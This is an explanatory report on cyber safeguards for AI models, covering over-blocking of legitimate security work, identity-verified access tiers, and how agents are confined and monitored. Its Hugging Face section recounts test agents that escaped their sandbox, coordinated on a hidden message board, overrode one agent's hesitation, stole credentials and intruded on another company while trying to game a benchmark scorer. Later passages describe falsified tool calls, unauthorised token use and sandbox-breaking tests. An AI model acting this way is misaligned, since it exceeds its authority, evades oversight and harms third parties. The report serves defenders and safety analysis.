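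Security researchers complained within days. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of X-Force Offensive Research at IBM, who wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, told TechCrunch that asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. These are anecdotes, but Anthropic later published a list of benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block, and secure coding was the first item.

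According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. This may explain the blog post complaint, since a post that includes exploit code could trigger the checks even if the user's question is innocent. After the switch, the conversation stays on the fallback model unless the user changes it back, in which case the same text may trigger the checks again.

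The help page also suggests that the cyber classifiers are among Anthropic's least precise. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates, even though Fable can help with routine cybersecurity tasks. It charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model writes anything, but only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. As of September, those categories were biology, distillation (using one model's answers to train another) and the development of frontier language models, and did not include cybersecurity.

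Because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, the gap between their scores is a fairly direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that the tasks were in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and GPU performance, and that none involved cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true reduction could be well above or below five points.

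*Agents' Last Exam*, another test of AI agents, gives a rough idea of how often the original Fable 5's safeguards diverted hard tasks to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on diverted tasks, and 22.0% overall, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. That is three times the 5% ceiling that Anthropic gave for sessions. Both figures cover all the safeguards, but benchmark tasks are not typical of ordinary use.

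Sending requests to a fallback model can also make an honest user less safe. paddo describes an Anthropic test in which attackers tried to subvert Fable 5.1. The safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks were against the fallback, and none succeeded in the 2,826 cases where Fable 5.1 answered directly.

### How the thresholds have moved since launch

Fable 5.1, released in September, came with looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that these safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic does not give the original false-positive rate, so how many remain is unknown.

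Some of the improvement came from a policy change. Anthropic now allows Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so requests that the classifiers used to block are now acceptable. Requests to do penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), write exploits or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model.

The November release reduced blocks further. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer blocks of all kinds. Two successive cuts of 60% would leave cyber interruptions at about a sixth of their level on Fable 5. This estimate is rough, because the September figures count false positives and interventions per session, while the November figure counts all cyber blocks. Blocks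 can also fall because a classifier misses more attacks, but Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep loosening the blocking threshold. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

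OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra with strict safeguards. Before the release, it warned that they would create more friction than it ultimately intended and could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. It said they might also affect long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of the interruptions come from Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI gave no figure for how often its safeguards disrupt legitimate work, so it is hard to say which company's safeguards disrupt it more.

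### Independent tests of refusals

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges between AI models and students in an American cyber defence competition, in which they protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too general to act on as refusals. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening, 34.3% for malware analysis, 18.9% for incident response and 0% for log analysis.

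The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. Removing these statements reduced refusals on the same tasks to 13.7%. The averages imply that only about 140 requests contained such a statement, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A model is right to give little weight to a claim it cannot verify, but here such claims made refusal more likely.

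The three models in the study date from 2024, and the newest safeguards work differently, so 12.2% is not an estimate for Fable or Astra. Refusal rates also vary widely between models. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) compares eight models on offensive security tasks. In one test, six models refused at most 5% of the time and GPT-5.2 refused 62%. In another, GPT-5.2 refused everything, so even defenders could not have used it for those tasks.

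In newer closed models, which only their providers can run, nearly all refusals come from systems outside the model. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a November study that includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, recorded 5,614 refusals for closed models, of which 5,586 (99.5%) came from provider filters and fallbacks. This should make over-blocking easier to fix, because a provider can adjust a filter without retraining the model. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of correctly helping with tasks, but its performance on the tasks it accepted made up for this.

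The filters have also started to act much earlier. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged about 367,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before a refusal, and GPT-6.1 Terra only about 1,500. An early block gives an attacker less help and wastes less of an honest user's time, but it is based on less evidence because less of the conversation has taken place.

In one of the study's comparisons, five of the seven closed models completed none of the risky stages. Of the other two, GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 21.6%. Attackers whom Fable diverts to Opus 4.8 may therefore still get useful help.

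### The dispute over strictness

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The security team asked commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done. The log contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own hardware and finished the analysis within hours, when it would usually take days.

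Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses, so the block on Fable was a mistake by the company's own standards. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the case does not show that commercial models generally fail incident responders. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

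Critics argue that strict thresholds weaken defenders while attackers use something else. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, or retrain one until it stops refusing, while many defenders have to use what their employer approves. In June, Katie Moussouris and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the government's restrictions on Fable. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws compared with other leading models. In terms of the decision rule, these critics think H is small.

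Evidence also suggests that C, the cost of refusing defenders, is large. In April Anthropic gave selected large American firms early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that these firms then disclosed more vulnerabilities, with no detectable fall in quality or slowdown in fixing them. Independent researchers who hunt bugs for rewards did not get access. They might gain less from it than a large firm with its own security team, but the result suggests that blocking them leaves some flaws unfound.

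The argument for a strict launch is that a provider can loosen a threshold later but cannot undo an attack. Anthropic has loosened its cyber safeguards twice since the summer. It also made its biology safeguards fire 85% less often on elementary biology and medical questions. It had originally accepted those false positives because, it said, misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". The realistic alternative to a strict launch in June may have been no public release, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners until it had safeguards it considered strong enough. Even imperfect safeguards can slow attackers down. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks described Fable's safeguards to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades", which probably won't stop the most determined attackers.

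Waiting also risks irreversible harm, because an attacker may find and use a flaw that a blocked defender would have fixed. The critics are most convincing about log analysis, secure coding and the search for ordinary bugs. Many models can help with these tasks, so strict blocking denies attackers very little. The critics are less convincing about long exploit chains. The open letter compares Mythos with other leading models, but OpenAI also blocks the public from using its models for that work, and an attacker who turns to an open model is limited to what that model can do. Anthropic's current policy fits this distinction quite well, since it allows Fable to find flaws in source code but not to write exploits for them.

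Better rules could reduce the conflict. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each request on five things: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the work is, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users ask for it. This approach would account for C and the base rate, both of which a ban on whole topics ignores. It would still give the same answer to a maintainer and an attacker who need the same exploit.

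Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, made a similar point about the Hugging Face case in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Kelley blamed the lack of a verified way for incident responders to get past the safeguards, rather than the safeguards themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes for approved defenders, but a team responding to an intrusion may not have time to apply.

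## How access to advanced cyber capabilities depends on verified identity

A provider that has checked who a user is can answer some requests that it should refuse from a stranger. In the decision rule for blocking, passing the check lowers p, the probability that a user's request is malicious. Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants for exploit-writing access is an attacker, and the check approves 90% of honest applicants and 5% of attackers. About 1 in 18,000 approved users is then an attacker. Without the check, the provider should refuse once the harm from helping an attacker exceeds about 1,000 times the harm from refusing an honest user. For approved users, that threshold rises to about 18,000 times.

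The benefit depends almost entirely on the check letting through only 5% of attackers. If half of them got through, about 1 in 1,800 approved users would be an attacker, and the check would have achieved little. Attackers have a strong reason to apply, so the provider needs evidence that is hard to fake.

### From partner lists to open applications

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for security work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the pilot used identity to help tell defenders from attackers who send the same request, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code". Researchers who wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Members were still not allowed to use the models to steal data, make malware or test systems without authorisation.

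In April, Anthropic took a narrower approach with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected. A company can vet and watch a short list of well-known partners fairly easily, but most people who find and fix bugs are not on such a list. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was meanwhile expanding its own programme from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The expansion came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests and can examine compiled software without the source code.

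By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, built the live attack and checked it by breaking into a test service. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the three answers differed mostly because of what OpenAI allowed each user.

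The most capable new models have tended to start with tighter access, so the programmes have not opened up steadily. In June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It did so at the US government's request and told the government who was taking part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The Next Web described the group as 20 "government-approved" partners, which goes further than OpenAI's wording, since sharing a list of names with the government does not mean the government approved it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public in July. In September, OpenAI's work with defenders on Astra also began with a limited set of organisations.

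Anthropic's restricted models have become easier to access. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page for defenders, the programme used to have a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic split it into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. An independent bug hunter with a paid account and a passport can now apply to use a Mythos model, whereas six months earlier Anthropic chose the users itself.

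### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's tiers differ mainly in how much offensive work they allow. The middle tier is for red teams, which attack their own organisation or a client to test its defences.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
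| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

Individuals who apply for Defense Access have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and business registration number. Applicants also describe the security work they do.

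Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. An established testing firm needs only one item, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a publicly listed vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can provide a recent contract, test report or client reference. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

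These requirements should stop most ordinary criminals. A patient criminal group could register a company, hire two certified testers and wait a year, but it would leave a trail of names and documents. A state intelligence service might accept that, and could probably find a real security firm to work through.

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems, and list the tasks they cannot carry out with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access. Anthropic does not say whether government officials can veto an application.

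Some activities remain prohibited in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

The last rule mostly catches people who carelessly state their intent. Anthropic's classifiers may also block work that an approved user's tier allows. By default, Anthropic stores approved users' data to monitor for misuse, but organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without data retention.

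### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI calls its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Red adds penetration testing, exploit development and advanced vulnerability research. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions.

To get Blue, a person must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and verify their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device that confirms a sign-in and does not work on a fake website. OpenAI turns off password sign-in and the usual email recovery for these accounts, so anyone who loses their keys may lose the account. In August, OpenAI gave existing members until 1 September to get a physical key, but later extended the deadline to 1 October.

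The benefits of each tier depend on the model. As of 30 November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra, it has an effect only in organisations that also have Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Red, and OpenAI also checks that API requests come from an approved internet address. So only organisations that have passed the stronger Red check can get looser safeguards on the models OpenAI rates Critical.

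After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and on newer models the user then has to turn it on for each request. If a program did not specify an access level, OpenAI used to give its request the highest level available to the account, but from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards it applies standard safeguards. This prevents an employee who uses the same account for ordinary coding from leaving exploit-writing capabilities on by accident.

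### How much more an approved user can do

OpenAI measured how often its models complete different kinds of security work with and without Daybreak Blue. The figures for advanced requests on GPT-5.6 Sol come from the August launch, and the others come from the Astra system card.

| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | Astra | Astra with Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
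| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced cyber requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | not given | 3.5% |

Blue also raised both models to 100% on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is real, and defenders could almost never get one from either model without Blue but nearly always could with it.

Blue makes very little difference to the advanced requests, which include developing exploit chains, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a machine. Red makes a big difference, with GPT-5.6-Cyber completing 95.0% of them, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In one example from OpenAI, a user asked for a tool to get past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypt the cookies stored by Chrome, which can let someone into the owner's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber provided the tool, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue both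 refused. A red team might need this tool to test a company's laptops, but a thief could also use it.

Most Blue members cannot get the results in the last column. OpenAI tested Astra with Blue's looser safeguards, but Blue members still get Astra with the standard safeguards unless they belong to an organisation with Red approval. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are a better guide for an independent researcher.

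Completion rates also do not measure how often approved users misuse the models. OpenAI gets these figures by sending prompts to a model and checking the results. A criminal with an approved account could send the same prompts and should expect the same success rate. To estimate the risk, outsiders would need to know how many approved accounts attackers control and how much of their activity OpenAI's monitoring catches.

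The 3.5% does not show that Blue is safe in the wrong hands either. An attacker does not always need a novel exploit chain, since one working exploit for a known flaw may be enough against an organisation that has not installed the fix. Astra with Blue completes 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits.

### A comparison with Zero Trust

Neither company describes its programme as Zero Trust, so the comparison here with Zero Trust's three principles (explicit checks, least privilege and assuming a breach) is not the companies' own.

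Both companies check the person or organisation fairly thoroughly, but they mostly take the user's word that they have permission to test the target. This is a serious gap, because an attack that is a legal test on one system can be a crime on another. Daybreak's rules forbid testing systems without permission, and red teams applying to Anthropic confirm that they get authorisation in advance. Specialized Access is somewhat stricter, since applicants must show that they are allowed to test that type of system. A provider could also ask users to prove that they control a website before a model attacks it, for example by placing a code on the site, but neither company lists this as a requirement. This check would help with live websites, but not with a copy of somebody else's software on the user's own machine.

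The programmes do better on least privilege. Anthropic's customers can give different teams different tiers, and an organisation with Red Team Access can add only members of the team named in its application. Anthropic advises customers to give no special access to employees who don't do security work. But its Team plan, a subscription for smaller groups, cannot split access between users, so if a company on that plan gets Defense Access, everyone on the plan has it.

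After a breach, the limits on the account matter more than the original identity check. Software enforces some of these limits, while others depend on the customer's promise. Anthropic does not sort its requirements this way, but the difference is fairly clear from its instructions.

| Control | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users | Software: if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the access |
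| Access only in chosen workspaces, roles or projects | Software, at both companies |
| Anthropic's limits on API keys | Software, in the Claude Console |
| Physical security keys for individual Blue members | Software: OpenAI checks during the application |
| Approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Software, at OpenAI |
| Background checks on staff | The customer's promise to Anthropic |
| Devices that the organisation controls | The customer's promise to Anthropic |
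| Limits on outbound network traffic | The customer's promise to Anthropic |

The promises have some value because an honest company may fix a weakness before it signs, and one that lies can lose its access. But a front company for an attacker will promise whatever is required, and an honest company may be wrong about its own controls. Many security teams have discovered that a network they thought was locked down was not.

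Defense Access currently allows API keys that expire within seven days. An API key is a secret string that a program uses to identify itself, and anyone who copies the key can usually use it. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in, and the Claude Console will not allow any API keys for this tier. The two higher tiers already have this ban on keys. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and gets a temporary credential.

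In OpenAI's lab tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working browser exploit chain and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. It produced an operating-system exploit within 12 hours. Someone who stole a new seven-day key to a similarly capable and permissive model would have time to do all of this before the key expired.

### Stolen accounts and mistaken approvals

Physical security keys protect well against stolen passwords and fake login pages. They do much less if malware is already running on an approved user's computer, because the malware can use the session the user has opened. Anthropic requires organisations to promise that they use managed devices with malware protection, but only for Specialized Access.

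After a thief gets into an account, the provider has to notice the change in behaviour. Account-level scoring works poorly on both stolen accounts and defenders' accounts, so a defender's stolen account may be especially hard to spot. It is also more useful to an attacker than an ordinary account.

The identity check can also go wrong. In August, OpenAI corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts it affected. OpenAI apologised and invited the people it had emailed to apply again. Most likely, Blue had admitted some people without checking them properly. OpenAI did not mention any misuse in its notice, so the incident is not evidence of an attack.

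The same notice shows how mistakes can hurt honest applicants. At the time, people who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not override the result or explain it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps a researcher who submitted a blurry passport photo but also gives fraudsters more attempts.

### Insiders and resale

An approved employee can turn against their employer, sell their access or use it for a private job. Identity checks deter some of this because the provider and employer know whose account it was. A background check may reveal an old conviction, but it cannot predict what somebody will do. Anthropic's user limits reduce the number of people who could misuse their access, and keeping records makes it easier to catch those who do. An employee's misuse may still look very much like their authorised work.

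If a company builds a product on a restricted model, its customers may gain abilities that the provider would never have given them directly. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for each outside service or product, and currently accepts two kinds. In a managed service, the approved firm's staff run Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model freely.

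OpenAI bans Daybreak members from reselling access or using it in products for customers. A separate partner programme is available to companies that want to do this. Axios reported that firms including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could build the models into their security products and services. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* also names Cloudflare as an example.

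Limiting what customers can ask and see is a sensible way to handle people the provider has not checked. An approved company that quietly ignores the rules is harder to catch, because its requests come from an approved workspace and the provider may not easily tell whether an employee or a paying stranger wrote them. Anthropic can remove a company that serves customers without permission, but only after discovering the violation.

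### Who is left out

Large organisations can most easily supply the evidence that these programmes require. A lone penetration tester, however skilled, cannot apply for the offensive tier at either company. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours people and companies that are already well known.

Access can also depend on location. OpenAI is taking steps to restrict access in jurisdictions it considers high-risk. A foreign grid operator that wants Anthropic's Specialized Access would have to let the US government take part in reviewing its application, which would include details of how it plans to attack its own grid. Some governments may not allow their grid operators to agree to this.

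The companies have partly answered this criticism. Individuals can apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, which cover much of defenders' daily work. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services in the US and abroad, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. This should help a small hospital or water company that cannot afford the models, but not a capable researcher who fails the identity check or lives in an ineligible country.

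Slow approval can shut out even an organisation that would qualify. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but Hugging Face finished its log analysis within hours with an open model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that Daybreak Blue fixes the gap that left Hugging Face's responders without frontier models, but it does so only for teams that get approval before they need it. A security team that might want these models in an emergency should apply now and test them on the kind of logs it would have to analyse.

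### Approval does not secure the customer

Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that passing a vendor's checks does not make a business ready to use cyber AI, and that the business needs its own guardrails. Goller similarly told Infosecurity Magazine that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". Illumio sells software that divides networks into separate zones, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

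OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. It also advises them to specify which systems an agent may touch and to review the agent's riskier actions before they run. OpenAI strongly encourages customers to use its automatic review of such actions, but does not require it.

OpenAI warns that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misuse and from "misalignment", in which the model does something harmful that its user did not ask for. For example, a verified, honest researcher could give an agent a legitimate task, and the agent could break into a system that nobody authorised it to access. Verifying the researcher's identity would not prevent this.

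## How AI agents with cyber skills are confined and monitored

Even when a user is honest and verified, their agent may take hundreds of steps with little supervision, and some of those steps may reach systems unrelated to its task. The software and network around the agent have to prevent that access.

### What a harness does

A model only produces text, so the software around it, called a harness, has to run the commands it writes and return the results. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), says that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model, and that mid-tier models in a good harness can perform comparably to the best models. Attackers can also use mid-tier models this way, so restricting access to the top models gives only limited protection.

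Cloudflare began its vulnerability research by giving a general coding agent a whole repository and asking it to find flaws. In a repository of 100,000 lines, one session could usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent before the agent ran out of working memory. Cloudflare's harness therefore splits up the work. One agent reads the repository, describes its structure and likely weak points, and writes a queue of narrow tasks. Each hunting agent gets one type of attack and a hint about where to look, and can compile and run test code in a scratch directory for that task. A validator agent with a different prompt then tries to disprove the hunters' findings, and cannot report findings of its own. Later stages merge duplicates and check whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside.

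Cloudflare built these features mainly to get better findings. Narrow tasks keep the model from drifting off task, and the validator removes false reports. They are weak security controls. A scratch directory keeps the files for different tasks apart, but it confines an agent only if something else stops the agent from leaving it. The validator checks whether a bug is real but not whether the agent stayed within its task, so an agent could break into a neighbouring system, report a genuine bug and pass validation.

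### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The agents were working on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

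Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which could reach the internet and fetched software for them.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation, but they found they could leave each other notes in the package service and used it as a message board. The tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved group 93% of the time. Outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the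 attack on Hugging Face.

On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. It tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through flaws in the package service, which OpenAI had provided for another purpose.

Agents then found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the public internet. According to Hugging Face, the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine used to process data. The attacker took more credentials from that machine and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face confirmed that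 the attacker reached some internal datasets and credentials, but found no tampering with its public models, datasets or apps.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Many agents already had the correct answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

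Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent paused over this concern, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. The failure to keep agents apart helped them share information and let one agent override another's caution.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, responders found that someone had taken over the package service. They rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion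 only on 20 July, after Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI's tools produced useful warnings, but the people who received them did not see how serious they were.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the attacker had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. JFrog worked with OpenAI on the package service, and Willison (2026) points out that the release notes list eight vulnerabilities.

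OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and temporarily blocked all outbound connections there. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes with two independent layers of network controls. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks. In August, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

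### Controls around an agent

Organisations can combine several controls, which observe different things.

| Control | What it can observe | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Attempts by the agent's code to use files, processes and devices | Access to anything outside the sandbox |
| Limits on outbound connections | Where each connection is going | Direct contact with unapproved destinations |
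| Short-lived credentials | Whether a credential is still valid | Use of a stolen credential after it expires |
| Gateway for model traffic | Prompts and answers that pass through it | Prompts or answers that break a rule |
| Portal for approved tools | Which agent uses which tool | Connections to unapproved tools through the portal |
| Logging | The actions that the system records | Nothing by itself |
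| Monitor that can pause a task | The agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning | The agent's next steps |

Sandboxes are software with flaws of their own, which a model that is good at finding flaws may exploit. OpenAI tested this with 22 challenges based on the kinds of components it uses internally. Astra broke 10, including four of the five runtimes (programs that execute code) and one of the three proxies that control outbound traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the vulnerabilities in the test were previously unknown. OpenAI puts further layers around its real runtimes, so breaking one would not free an agent, but the results are a strong argument against relying on a single layer.

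Limits on outbound connections fail when an agent misuses a destination that the rules allow, as happened with the package service. Hugging Face also found that the attacker used public services to control the intrusion. A company may be unable to block such services if its staff use them every day. Blocking every connection is safer and may be practical for an agent that only reads source code, but it does not work for one that has to download software or test a live website.

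A short-lived credential helps little if an agent can get a new one. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package service, and agents used it to gain administrator access. Agents later obtained the key that the service used to sign credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found copies of this material and made themselves new administrator credentials, so shorter expiry times would have made little difference. Giving each agent its own credential, with very few rights, is at least as important as making credentials expire quickly.

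Newer models can still misuse credentials. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 54,218 simulated tasks based on its employees' coding work. Astra received fewer flags for serious unauthorised behaviour (34, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol), but more for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

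A gateway sits between a company's AI tools and the models they use. Cloudflare uses one to score and record its internal AI traffic. Cloudflare has found the records more useful than blocking traffic, because it had to learn what its engineers were building before it could write sensible rules. A gateway misses traffic that does not pass through it, such as requests to a model running on an engineer's laptop. It can record a command the model writes and the result the harness sends back, but it cannot independently check what the command did.

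Cloudflare's portal gives agents access to company systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Administrators manage the approved connections in one place, and the portal logs every action. An approved tool can still be dangerous, as OpenAI's package service was. An agent that finds a credential may also be able to skip the portal and connect to a system directly. The systems behind the portal therefore need to refuse direct connections from agents.

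Logs let Hugging Face reconstruct the attack, but they are only useful if complete and accurate. METR found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two organisations may have been looking at different records. METR also had to rely heavily on AI tools, which it considers often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In any case, organisations should record an agent's actions from outside its environment and store the records where the agent cannot change them.

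### OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions

Unlike OpenAI's misuse classifiers, Astra's misalignment monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the agent, such as deleting data or sending sensitive files elsewhere. It reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes as it works). It covers Astra in ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's main API for agents, but not on an older API where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

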